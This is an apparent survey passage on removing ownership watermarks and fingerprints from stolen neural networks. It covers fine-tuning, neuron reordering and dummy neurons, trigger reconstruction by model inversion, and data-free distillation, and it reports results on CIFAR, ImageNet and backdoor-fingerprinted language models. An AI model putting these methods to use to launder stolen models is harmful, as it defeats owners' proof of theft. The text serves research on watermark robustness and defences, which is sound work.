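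Chen and colleagues conclude that the source of the unlabelled images matters little when the attacker starts from the stolen weights. This holds if the attacker also has some labelled data. With 20% of CIFAR-10, switching sources changed accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Without labelled data, the network watermarked with adversarial images reached 91.6% accuracy with STL-10 but only 85.7% with ImageNet32.

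A thief may also want the stolen network for a different task. Chen and colleagues tested this with the 5,000 labelled STL-10 pictures. A new network trained on these pictures reached only 66% accuracy. Networks stolen from ImageNet32 and fine-tuned with both refinements reached 92.5% to 93.3%, slightly more than the same networks fine-tuned without trying to remove the watermark. This thief needed none of the owner's data and lost no accuracy by removing the watermark, because adapting the network to a new task requires fine-tuning anyway.

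### Other ways to reduce the data needed

Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, try to make better use of a small labelled set. Because many triggers cover part of a picture, the researchers make ten copies of each clean picture, fill a random rectangle in each copy with noise, and train the network to classify the copies correctly. They also penalise differences between the network's internal representations of the clean and covered versions.

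With 20% of CIFAR-10, this method reduced the share of pasted-pattern and added-noise triggers that still worked to below 10%, and it lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points. With 10% of the dataset, results were uneven, and under one version of the method 97% of triggers with a pasted pattern still worked. Triggers unrelated to the task were harder to remove, and 14% to 17% of them still worked with 20% of the data.

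Liu and colleagues report that REFIT often fails, but they ran it at learning rates of 0.001 to 0.005 and with a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), so their results are weak evidence of how it performs at its recommended settings. The results do confirm that the learning rate has a large effect. Fine-tuning with 20% of CIFAR-10 left all of the unrelated triggers intact at a rate of 0.001, but only 22% at 0.005.

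Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, reduce the damage by targeting the neurons that likely respond to the watermark. For each class, they search for the smallest patch that, when pasted onto the thief's clean pictures, makes the network assign them to that class. If the owner trained the network to respond to a pattern, the search tends to find a patch with a similar effect. They then set to zero the neurons that respond much more strongly to pictures with the patch, and retrain the network on correctly labelled pictures with and without it.

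The method needed only about 36 pictures per class, or 0.6% of the training set, to remove three types of trigger from CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy fell by 2.6 to 4.9 points. One picture per class was too few. One of the three trigger types was an easy target. It used pictures of the digit 1, all labelled "airplane", and an unmarked network could give that answer 52% of the time, so the owner would need a very high threshold.

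Aiken and colleagues used 10.8% of the training data to attack the abstract-image watermark of Adi and colleagues. The network's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% when the watermark had been added after training, and from 91.9% to 84.7% when it had been present from the start of training.

Aiken and colleagues argue that a cleaned model is useless only if it does worse than a model trained from scratch on the same limited data. This is a sensible standard for a thief, and much looser than a limit of 5 points. By this standard, the results with 36 pictures per class are impressive, since nobody could train a comparable network on those pictures alone. The 84.7% result is less impressive because Chen and colleagues reached 87.4% from scratch with 20% of CIFAR-10, so a thief with 10.8% might gain little from stealing the model.

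Two related attacks also combine fine-tuning with another step. *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks* (2021) reconstructs the trigger with a second network and needs at most 10% of the training data. *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distorts the pictures by adding a faint pattern and shifting their geometry, so that the model no longer recognises the triggers. Light fine-tuning then preserves the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

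An attack that targets the watermark more precisely may not even need data. *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers* (2026) studies watermarks in the layers that rescale signals inside a network. In most of its experiments, an attack without data removed more of the watermark and preserved more accuracy than fine-tuning on the attacker's own examples.

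Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, start with no labelled data. They use many more pictures, 20,000 to 50,000, and label them with the stolen model. They first train with a penalty on the size of the weights, which erases the trigger answers and lowers accuracy, then fine-tune without the penalty until accuracy returns. They also train new networks on the same labels, and these lose 2.4 to 3.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

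These results are weaker than they look. The new network still matched 20% of the abstract images, above the threshold of about 15% that Lukas and colleagues calculated for such triggers. In the two-stage attack, Shafieinejad and colleagues decided when to end the first stage by using the trigger score, which a real thief would not know.

### Whether a share of the training set is a fair stand-in

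Most of these studies simulate an attacker's data by taking part of the owner's data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on images that the stolen network had already seen, and point out that a real attacker's images need not come from the training set. Shafieinejad and colleagues call their data public, but for CIFAR-10 it was the half of the standard training set that the owner had not used. For CIFAR-100 they let the owner's and the attacker's images overlap, because separating them would have lowered accuracy by about 10%.

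This overstates what a thief could do, because pictures from one collection share the same cropping, class definitions and balance between classes. Pictures that someone collects independently will not exactly match the owner's in any of these respects. Liu and colleagues doubt that thieves could gather many unlabelled pictures from the same source, and warn that pictures from elsewhere may reduce accuracy. In the tests with unlabelled pictures alone, other sources worked well for CIFAR-10 but poorly for ImageNet32, which partly addresses their concern.

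But the owner's pictures may also make removal harder. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, marked CIFAR-10 networks with five trigger-set schemes and fine-tuned them on pictures the networks had not seen, which weakened all five watermarks. When they then retrained the networks on the owner's original pictures, without any triggers, the watermark often came back, sometimes completely.

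Their explanation is that gentle fine-tuning leaves the weights close to the original solution, and training on the original pictures moves them back to it. The effect was clearest after fine-tuning at their lowest rate, 0.0001, and with triggers unrelated to the task. Watermarks that used text pasted into pictures as triggers mostly did not recover. A thief who fine-tunes on part of the training set may therefore be partly restoring the watermark, and the same number of new pictures from the same source might remove it more effectively. A direct comparison of the two would settle this.

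The finding gives owners another reason to keep their training data private. An owner might revive a weakened watermark in a suspect copy by retraining it on the original pictures before testing it. The owner would need a way to retrain the copy, such as a fine-tuning service or a neutral party that holds the weights. The method failed on copies trained from scratch on the stolen model's answers.

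The largest doubt is whether these results hold for other subject matter. CIFAR and ImageNet show everyday objects, and photographs of those are easy to find. Aiken and colleagues give medical data as an example of data that is hard or expensive to obtain. For a classifier of rare scans, the nearest public images may resemble the training data even less than the unfamiliar classes in ImageNet32 resembled the familiar ones. The losses of 5 to 10 points on ImageNet32 are probably a better guide to such cases than the CIFAR-10 results.

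### Tests on larger models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on language models use the same damage-and-repair approach with very little data. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked planted triggers, or "fingerprints", in three models with about 7 billion weights each. They fine-tuned each model on 300 dialogues with the answers shuffled so that none fitted its question, which broke the link between the triggers and their answers. They then repaired the model with 600 intact dialogues. All the dialogues came from Guanaco, a public dataset.

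The attack was tested on three types of fingerprint in each of three models, and in all nine cases the share of triggers that worked fell from 100% to zero. For the type that uses rare tokens as triggers, perplexity rose from 4.1–4.8 to 6.9–9.1, so the repaired models predicted text noticeably worse than the marked ones. For the other two types, perplexity ended lower than before the attack. Planting the fingerprint may have harmed those models, or the test text may resemble the dialogues used for the repair.

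Nine hundred public dialogues are negligible next to the text used to train such models. Withholding the training data would not have protected these fingerprints. The result may not extend to every watermark, however. Owners usually add such fingerprints by briefly fine-tuning a finished model, and a watermark present throughout training could be harder to remove without hurting the model's performance. In Aiken and colleagues' networks, removal reduced accuracy more when the watermark had been there from the start.

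*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack on a partly different set of fingerprints. Ordinary fine-tuning removed none of them, while the method of Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases. However, the method needed different training settings for each fingerprint, and a thief who does not know which fingerprint the owner used would struggle to find settings that remove it and preserve the model. Chen and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing which watermark they were attacking, since they tuned the learning rate for each one.

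Watermarks that appear in everything a model writes also weaken under fine-tuning on public text. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) evaluated existing methods for open models and found none durable against common changes such as fine-tuning. Bakshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on public web text made their own watermark harder to detect, along with that of Christ and colleagues and two others. They add that users can unintentionally weaken a watermark, since training a model to follow instructions may weaken the watermark in its answers to instructions while leaving it strong in general text.

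## Removal by editing the weights with little or no data

Fine-tuning needs examples to repair the damage it does to the network. Some edits to the weights do no damage, so a thief can make them without examples. These edits work against messages written into the weights. The owner reads such a message from particular weights in a particular order, but many arrangements of weights compute exactly the same function, so a thief can switch to one in which the owner can no longer read the message.

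Trigger sets are harder to remove this way because the thief has to change how the network behaves. *Neural Dehydration*, the attack by Lu and colleagues, replaces the missing examples with artificial ones reconstructed from the stolen network.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an incoming weight and adds up the results. In most image classifiers, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and its outgoing weights determine how strongly this output affects the next layer. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

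h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

y = 4h₁ + h₂

Suppose the owner has hidden one bit in the outgoing weights (4, 1) and reads it as in the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, with the secret key (1, −2). The thief can flip the bit in two ways without changing the output:

| Version | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Owner's sum | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) | max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) | 4h₁ + h₂ | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |
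| Neurons swapped | max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) | max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) | h₁ + 4h₂ | 1 − 8 = −7 | 0 |
| Second neuron rescaled | max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) | max(0, x₁ − x₂/3) | 4h₁ + 3h₂ | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 |

With x₁ = x₂ = 1, all three versions output 14, and they agree on every other input. Swapping the neurons only changes the order in which their contributions are added. Rescaling divides a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and multiplies its outgoing weight by 3. These changes cancel because max(0, az) = a·max(0, z) for any positive a.

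A third edit flips signs. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each signal z using four numbers:

output = γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, recorded during training, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. If the thief reverses the signs of μ, γ and the incoming weights, which reverses the sign of z, the minus signs cancel and the output stays the same. One published watermark stores its message in the signs of the γ values. The message was supposed to be protected because small changes to these values badly damage a network, but this combination of flips changes the message without doing any damage.

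*And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) applied random combinations of the three edits to networks with nine different watermarks. This made the watermark messages nearly random, and the networks worked exactly as before. The attack needs no data or training, and the thief does not have to know which watermark the owner used. The owner cannot try every order of the neurons, because a layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

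### Adding neurons that do nothing

*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) had already proposed a defence against reordering. The owner uses specially generated inputs to recover the neurons' original order, then restores it before reading the message. This was effective in the paper's experiments when the thief had only reordered the neurons.

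A thief can also change how many neurons there are. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, added dummy neurons, which leave the output of the network unchanged. The simplest kind has an outgoing weight of zero, but an owner can easily find and delete it. Two other kinds are harder to spot:

- **Cancelling neurons:** the thief adds a group of neurons with the same incoming weights and with outgoing weights that sum to zero, such as 5 and −5.
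- **Split neurons:** the thief replaces a neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights sum to the original one. In the example, two copies with outgoing weights 7 and −3 could replace the first neuron, whose outgoing weight is 4.

After such a split, the example network has three outgoing weights but the key still has two entries, so the owner cannot compute the sum. Yan and colleagues therefore let the owner delete the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes matched. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons still made the message unrecognisable. Accuracy did not change; for example, a CIFAR-10 network with the watermark of Uchida and colleagues classified 91.55% of test pictures correctly before and after the attack.

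One of the nine watermarks held up better. It stores a QR code in the pattern of weights left after the owner deletes the less useful ones, and the owner could still recognise the code after correcting the size mismatch.

Dummy neurons also make the copy larger. The number of weights between two layers is proportional to the product of their sizes, so adding 5% more neurons to every layer adds about 10% more weights, and adding 50% more neurons more than doubles the number of weights. The extra weights require more computation every time the thief runs the copy, whereas reordering and rescaling add no computation.

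### Undoing the edits

Yan and colleagues also tried to reverse their own attack. Starting at the first layer, their method groups neurons whose incoming weights are proportional to each other, merges each group into one neuron and deletes it if its outgoing weights sum to zero. This removed the dummy neurons but did not recover any of the nine messages, because the owner did not know how the thief had rescaled the weights. They conclude that an owner who has the original network can recover the message by comparing it with the stolen one.

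Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, compare neurons by their outputs rather than their weights. They run the suspect network on a small set of inputs, which can be artificial, and group neurons whose outputs stay in a fixed proportion to one another. They then merge the neurons in each group and adjust every later layer that uses their outputs.

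They tested this on nine watermarks in four types of network, all trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Every message returned to its pre-attack score, with no loss of accuracy. The repair usually took around ten seconds. The method left the structure of unattacked networks unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues write that their method does not need the original network, but these results depend on it because they match up the neurons by comparing the repaired weights with the original ones. Without this comparison, eight of the nine messages had only 33% to 61% of their bits correct, where guessing gives 50%. The ninth, from a watermark that the owner reads with a small trained network, had 90% to 99% correct.

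Most owners will have kept the original network, so needing it is a mild requirement. But an owner who can match a suspect network to the original neuron by neuron hardly needs a watermark, because independently trained networks would not match this way. These edits therefore work best against owners who only read the watermark message and do not compare the networks.

A thief could make the match less exact by fine-tuning the copy after the edits, but more than light fine-tuning would again require examples to preserve accuracy. The repair does not carry changes across attention or layer normalisation, two components of most language models, so the results provide little evidence about those models.

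### Pruning as a baseline for triggers

Edits that preserve the function a network computes cannot remove a trigger set, because the edited copy still produces the same outputs for the triggers. Some owners use both a trigger set and a watermark in the weights, so a thief has to defeat both.

The simplest way to change a network's behaviour without data is pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero in the hope that the watermark depends on them more than the task does. Lu and colleagues pruned 80% of the weights in CIFAR-10 networks with five trigger sets. In three networks the trigger score fell below the decision threshold, but only one of those kept at least 90% of its original accuracy, and another's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 41.9%. After pruning, a network with a watermark designed to share neurons with the main task still classified 92.2% of test pictures correctly, and all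 its triggers still worked.

### Reconstructing the triggers

Pruning fails because it does not distinguish the weights that matter for the triggers from those that matter for the task. Lu and colleagues use the network itself to tell them apart. Owners usually train a network on its triggers many times so that it memorizes them reliably, but this repetition also makes it easier to reconstruct similar triggers from the weights.

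The reconstruction uses model inversion, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of artificial pictures. For each class c, the thief starts with a batch B of 250 random pictures x̂ᵢ and changes them to minimise

Σᵢ L(f(x̂ᵢ), c) + 0.01·R₂(B) + 0.03·R_TV(B) + 0.1·R_BN(B).

The first term is small when the stolen network f assigns the pictures to class c with high probability. R₂ penalises extreme pixel values, and R_TV penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, since natural pictures are mostly smooth.

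The last term uses the means and variances in the batch-normalisation layers:

R_BN(B) = Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(B) − μₗ‖² + ‖σₗ²(B) − σₗ²‖² ).

For each layer l, μₗ and σₗ² are the means and variances recorded during training, and μₗ(B) and σₗ²(B) are the values that the artificial pictures produce. Minimising the difference makes the network respond to the artificial pictures, on average, as it did to its training data, which included the triggers. Lu and colleagues leave the last two of these layers out of the comparison so that the pictures can differ more from ordinary members of the class.

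Matching the statistics separately for each class is meant to concentrate as many traces of the triggers as possible in each batch, even though the statistics describe the training data of all classes together. An existing inversion method that mixes the classes produces more realistic pictures, of the kind researchers use to train new models, but they contain less of the watermark. For a watermark with white squares as triggers and frogs as the target class, the existing method produced recognisable frogs, while the class-by-class method produced pictures with white patches. Unlearning the realistic frogs left almost all the triggers working.

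### Finding the target class and unlearning the triggers

Next, the thief checks whether all the triggers share one target class. If they do, the network was trained on more varied pictures with that label, and more often, so its answers for that class should be harder to disturb. Lu and colleagues add random noise to the reconstructed pictures and to the network's weights, and measure how often the network still gives the expected answer for each class. If one class's rate is more than 40 percentage points above every other's, they treat it as the target class and discard the pictures for the other classes.

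They set this margin high because wrongly assuming a shared target class is worse for the attack than missing one. On CIFAR-10, missing a shared target class lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, but the attack still removed the watermark. When the attack wrongly assumed a shared target class, more than 90% of the abstract-image triggers of Adi and colleagues still worked.

The reconstructed pictures also contain features of ordinary pictures, and unlearning those features would damage the network. The thief therefore looks for the neurons that respond most consistently to the batch, which tend to be neurons that ordinary members of the class also activate. The thief then uses the half of the pictures that activates these neurons most strongly as a substitute for normal data, and the other half as a substitute for triggers.

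Finally, the thief fine-tunes the stolen network for ten epochs. For watermarks with one target class, the normal stand-ins keep their label and the trigger stand-ins get random other labels. The thief adds any available real pictures. Without any, the training set is 250 artificial pictures from one class, and a lower learning rate (0.003 instead of 0.01) helps limit the damage to the other nine classes.

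For watermarks with several target classes, Lu and colleagues use only the trigger stand-ins from all classes and label nearly all of them as the class whose answers were easiest to disturb. They leave out the normal stand-ins, which overlap too much with the triggers and could preserve the watermark. Without them, only real pictures can maintain the network's accuracy.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows test accuracy before and after the attack. The transfer pictures come from CIFAR-100, and the stolen network labels them. Only the first five of the ten watermarks have a single target class.

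| Watermark | Before | 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures | 2,000 transfer pictures | No pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | 93.8% | 93.1% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| Added noise | 94.1% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 88.6% |
| Unrelated pictures | 93.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| Pixel pattern, one target class | 93.3% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| White squares | 94.0% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| Abstract images | 93.9% | 86.0% | 80.4% (not removed) | Not tested |
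| Adversarial pictures | 93.0% | 88.1% | 86.2% | Not tested |
| Exponential weighting | 92.9% | 88.2% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Hidden logo | 91.2% | 90.1% | 88.8% | Not tested |
| Pixel pattern, several target classes | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.0% | Not tested |

With 1,000 labelled pictures, reconstruction brought all ten trigger scores below the threshold, and every network kept at least 90% of its accuracy. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning method, using the same pictures, met both conditions for only two of the ten. Reconstruction can therefore replace much of the data that fine-tuning needs. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Lu and colleagues used the same settings for every watermark.

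Lu and colleagues count nine successes out of ten with transfer pictures. However, the exponential-weighting network narrowly misses their own rule, since 83.5% is slightly less than nine tenths of 92.9%. The abstract-image watermark survived, with about 31 of its 100 triggers still working. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on the transfer pictures partly preserves this watermark because the pictures activate some of the same neurons as the abstract images.

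Without any pictures, the attack removed all five watermarks it covered and lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 5.5 points. The five it did not cover were also the ones whose removal lowered accuracy the most when the thief had data, apart from the hidden logo. The test therefore does not show that a thief without data can remove trigger sets in general.

Under the stricter 5-point rule of Lukas and colleagues, removal succeeds in eight of ten cases with labelled pictures, six of ten with transfer pictures and four of five with no pictures.

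### Weaker results on a harder task

The attack was much less successful on CIFAR-100. With 1,000 labelled pictures, or ten per class, three of the ten trigger scores fell below the threshold. Without data, one of five did, and accuracy fell by 2.6 to 14.8 points.

Some of these failures were narrow, because the thresholds are low with so many classes. After removal without data, about 4 of the 100 pasted-text triggers still worked, above the threshold of 2.4. But for two other watermarks, about 20 triggers in 100 still worked, which is strong evidence of copying.

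The attack also takes more computation when there are more classes, because the thief has to reconstruct a batch for each one. Lu and colleagues suggest reconstructing several classes at once to save time. They tested nothing larger than CIFAR-100, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a network trained on full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes.

### What batch normalisation reveals about the training data

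The means and variances in batch-normalisation layers summarise the training data. ResNet-18, the network in the CIFAR-10 experiments, stores 9,600 of these numbers, while the training pictures contain about 154 million pixel values. The numbers are far too few to contain the pictures, but a thief can learn from them how a typical batch of pictures activates each layer. The network needs these numbers to run, so they are in the stolen file even if the owner withholds the dataset.

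An owner could make the batch-normalisation means and variances harder to obtain. Once training is over, a batch-normalisation layer only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so the owner can merge it into the layer before it without changing the network's outputs. The distributed file then no longer lists the means and variances separately. Merging would not help if the thief obtained the unmerged version.

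Removing the statistics might not stop the attack either. Lu and colleagues' MNIST network has no batch-normalisation layers, so they dropped the term that uses these statistics. Without any data, the attack still brought all five trigger scores below the threshold, and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 9.6 points. However, handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs, and inversion may depend more on the statistics for complex images.

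Most language models have no such layers. They usually use layer normalisation or a variant of it, which calculates its statistics for each input and stores none from training, so someone who steals a language model cannot use this term of the objective. They also cannot adjust text in tiny steps, as they could with pixels, because text consists of separate tokens. Lu and colleagues suggest that prompting a language model might recover information about its watermark instead, but they did not test this.

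### Defences and what they cost the owner

Lu and colleagues tested three defences on CIFAR-10, each aimed at a different step of their attack.

Differential privacy makes reconstruction harder by adding random noise to the gradients during training, which limits how much the network can learn from any single example, including a trigger. The watermark survived all six tests, which covered pasted text and abstract images at three noise levels. But the noise lowered accuracy before any attack from about 94% to 78–80% at the lowest level and 53–57% at the highest, a loss few owners would accept to protect a watermark.

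The owner of a watermark with several target classes can disrupt the search for them by adding decoy triggers that all share one label. With 200 decoys, the search wrongly detected only one target class, and nearly all the real triggers survived the attack. The decoys lowered the network's accuracy by about 3% on average. A thief with some real pictures could probably get around this defence by skipping the search and always using the version of the attack that assumes several target classes, since it also removed watermarks with only one.

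Larger trigger sets make it harder to separate normal stand-ins from trigger stand-ins, because the triggers make up more of what the network has learned about the target class. Lu and colleagues increased the number of triggers from 100 to between 1,000 and 5,000 for two watermarks, and both survived at every size. The pasted-text watermark survived narrowly with 1,000 triggers, and the white-square watermark survived clearly with 5,000. The number of triggers alone does not determine whether a watermark survives, since the attack had removed one with 500 triggers by unlearning only 125 artificial pictures.

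The larger sets reduce the accuracy of the owner's model by 1.9 to 5.3 points. Lu and colleagues point out that a thief with real pictures, even from another source, can skip the splitting step and make the attack effective again. The owner would therefore give up accuracy mainly for protection against thieves who have no pictures.

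## Training a new model on synthetic examples

A thief can use distillation to train a new network rather than modify the owner's. The new network, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of the stolen one, the teacher. The student starts from random weights, so it does not contain a message written into the teacher's weights, and it should not learn the trigger answers unless its training exposes them.

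Distillation needs many inputs, so a thief without pictures has to generate them. This already works for small image classifiers. In one study, the owner's test did not detect any of three different watermarks in student models trained on synthetic pictures, though the students' accuracy was 6 to 9 points below the original model's. But synthetic pictures can also transfer a watermark to the student, which clean real pictures did not do in the same tests.

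### How a student learns from a stolen model

A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class i and turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a number τ, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Suppose a picture of a cat gets scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and less than 1%. At τ = 4, they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The higher temperature gives the small probabilities more influence on training, so the student also learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

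With tᵢ for the teacher's probabilities and sᵢ for the student's, the student minimises

loss = τ² × average over inputs x of Σᵢ tᵢ(x) log(tᵢ(x)/sᵢ(x)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two networks agree exactly. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. A second version of distillation matches the networks' features, the internal numbers from which a classifier computes its scores.

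The loss does not use correct labels, so the thief needs only inputs on which the teacher's answers are informative. These inputs do not have to resemble any particular kind of data.

### Ways to manufacture the inputs

One approach trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, in competition with the student. The student learns to agree with the teacher, while the generator G learns to produce pictures on which they disagree:

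min over S, max over G, of the average of KL(T(G(z)) ‖ S(G(z))),

where T is the teacher, S the student and z the random numbers. The generator therefore keeps finding what the student has not yet learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAE-DFKD*, add two terms to the generator's objective. One rewards pictures that the teacher assigns to an intended class, and the other matches the stored batch-normalisation statistics. They note that generators still tend to produce many worthless pictures, and that quality varies between classes.

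Model inversion, which Lu and colleagues used to reconstruct triggers, adjusts the pixels of individual pictures instead. A third approach uses a public image generator such as Stable Diffusion, with the stolen model guiding what it produces.

Three methods were important in the early development of data-free distillation. DAFL (2019) trained a generator using the teacher's class predictions. DeepInversion (2020) optimised pictures directly and introduced the batch-normalisation term. Contrastive model inversion, or CMI (2021), added a reward for pictures that differ from earlier ones. The table shows results that Zhang and colleagues compiled. In the first two columns, the teacher is a ResNet-34 and the student is a somewhat smaller ResNet-18. In the last column, the student is much smaller than its teacher.

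| Student's training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, much smaller student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFL | 92.2% | 74.5% | 22.5% |
| DeepInversion | 93.3% | 61.3% | 53.8% |
| CMI | 94.8% | 77.0% | 57.9% |
| CAE-DFKD | 95.1% | 77.8% | 62.7% |
| Real pictures | 95.2% | 77.1% | 65.3% |
| (Teacher) | 95.7% | 78.1% | 75.8% |

The first two columns matter most because a thief can choose a student about as large as the stolen network. In those columns, the best students trained without real pictures do as well as students trained on them. None of these experiments involved a watermark, but they show that on CIFAR-sized tasks a thief can now train an accurate new network without real pictures.

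### ImageNet-sized tasks

The same methods do much worse on ImageNet, which has full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. *PRISM* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distilled a ResNet-34 with 73.3% accuracy into a ResNet-18. A ResNet-18 trained on the real pictures reached 69.7%, but those trained with CMI and two later inversion methods reached only 37% to 40%.

He et al. attribute this to the size of the search. The teacher outputs 1,000 numbers for a picture made up of about 150,000, so very many pictures fit the same output, and most of them are noise. The synthetic pictures also lack variety. On a 100-class subset, 97% of the pictures from one inversion method fell within the range of the real ones, but they covered only 51% of that range.

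Their own method, PRISM, starts from Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, and during some of the steps PRISM uses the teacher's scores and batch-normalisation statistics to steer the picture towards resembling the teacher's training data. With 140,000 such pictures, about a ninth of the size of ImageNet, the student reached 65.1% accuracy. On the 100-class subset, PRISM made as many pictures as the real training set contains, and the student reached 83.5%, compared with 83.4% for a student trained on real pictures.

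Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of photographs, so this attack is not data-free in the sense used here. The thief benefits from public pictures without handling them, but only for subjects the generator can depict. The thief also has to know what the classes are. An earlier method produced butterflies when given only the class name "papillon", a breed of toy spaniel.

Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026), in *IDeaL*, use neither photographs nor a generator trained on them. They start from "dead leaves", computer-drawn patterns of overlapping shapes, and adjust the pixels using four teachers. The teachers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and have no batch-normalisation statistics to match. The method instead makes the teachers' internal representations as varied as possible. For each layer l it computes a table Γₗ of the similarities between all pairs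 of the P patches in a picture, and minimises

(1/P²) Σₗ ‖Γₗ − I‖²,

where I is the table for patches that have nothing in common with one another. A similar term makes whole pictures differ. The student then learns to match the features of all four teachers, whose own ImageNet accuracies range from 78.4% to 84.0%.

| Number of pictures | Real ImageNet pictures | Plain dead leaves | Optimised dead leaves |
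|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.6% | 64.7% | 74.1% |
| 10,000 | 77.0% | 66.6% | 77.0% |
| 100,000 | 81.7% | 67.1% | 78.0% |
| 1 million | 83.2% | 66.9% | 78.2% |

The optimised patterns work as well as real pictures up to about 10,000, after which adding more hardly helps. This result shows that a student can acquire good features from patterns alone, and that removing batch normalisation does not protect a network from this kind of copying. However, Yavuz and colleagues measured accuracy by training a final classification layer on the student's features with labelled ImageNet pictures, so a thief without any pictures might not be able to produce a classifier with 78% accuracy.

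The figures are lower when the student has to learn the classification itself. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) distils one vision transformer into a smaller one, using a set of synthetic pictures at most 5% the size of the ImageNet training set. Its student reaches 36.3%, about twice the 18.3% and 16.2% that students of two earlier methods reach under the same limit. More pictures would presumably help, but they take time to make. *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) describes inverting high-resolution pictures from large vision transformers as inefficient, and makes it up to 3.79 times faster by no longer optimising the background.

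On ImageNet, a thief with no outside help loses about half of the teacher's accuracy, while a thief with a public image generator loses about 8 points. Part of the 8-point loss comes from the student being smaller than the teacher, since training it on real pictures would still have left it nearly 4 points short.

### IPRemover

*IPRemover* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-stage distillation attack designed to defeat watermarks and fingerprints together. The thief has the stolen weights but no pictures, and does not know which protection the owner used.

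In the first, the thief manufactures a training set. For every small batch, the thief draws random labels y and random numbers z, and trains a new generator g from scratch to minimise

H(v(g(z)), y) + Σₗ αₗ Bₗ.

H measures how far the victim network v is from giving the intended labels, and Bₗ is the batch-normalisation mismatch in layer l. CMI also optimises z, but Zong and colleagues found that this made the pictures of a class look almost the same, so they don't change z after drawing it. They also draw the weights αₗ at random for each batch, so that different batches emphasise different layers. The thief keeps only the pictures that the victim network classifies as intended. For CIFAR-10, Zong and colleagues made 5,000 pictures per class, as many as in the real training set.

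In the second stage, the thief trains a new network on these pictures and their labels, without consulting the victim's probabilities.

The third stage uses those probabilities to improve the new network, but dilutes them. With p for the new network's probabilities and v for the victim's, the loss is

H(p, y) + β · KD(p, εv + (1 − ε)q),

where KD is the distillation loss and β sets its weight. The self-teaching term q comes from the new network itself. It gives a fixed high probability Q to the class that the new network currently predicts and divides the rest equally among the other K − 1 classes. With ten classes and Q = 0.91, for example, each of the others gets 0.01.

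The mixture makes the copy less like the victim, because the victim's small probabilities reflect how it differs from other networks trained on the same task, while those in q are all equal and contain no such information. With ε = 1 the third stage is ordinary distillation, and with ε = 0 it does not use the victim.

Zong and colleagues tested the attack on three watermarks and three fingerprints. One watermark is the adversarial-picture scheme that Chen and colleagues also attacked. The other two, entangled watermarks and CosWM, are meant to survive distillation. Two of the fingerprints, IPGuard and DeepJudge, use slightly altered pictures that fool the victim and should also fool its copies. The third, MetaFinger, uses noisy pictures that only the victim and its copies should classify correctly. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

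| Owner's test | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Score that identifies a copy | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermark | 92.2% | 83.7% | above 10% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial-picture watermark | 93.3% | 85.2% | above 87% | 84.0% |
| CosWM watermark | 82.4% | 75.2% | above 8.0 | 1.9 |
| IPGuard fingerprint | 93.3% | 83.7% | above 0 | 0 |
| DeepJudge fingerprint | 93.3% | 83.7% | below 0.326 | 0.426 |
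| MetaFinger fingerprint | 90.9% | 83.0% | above 62% | 44.3% |

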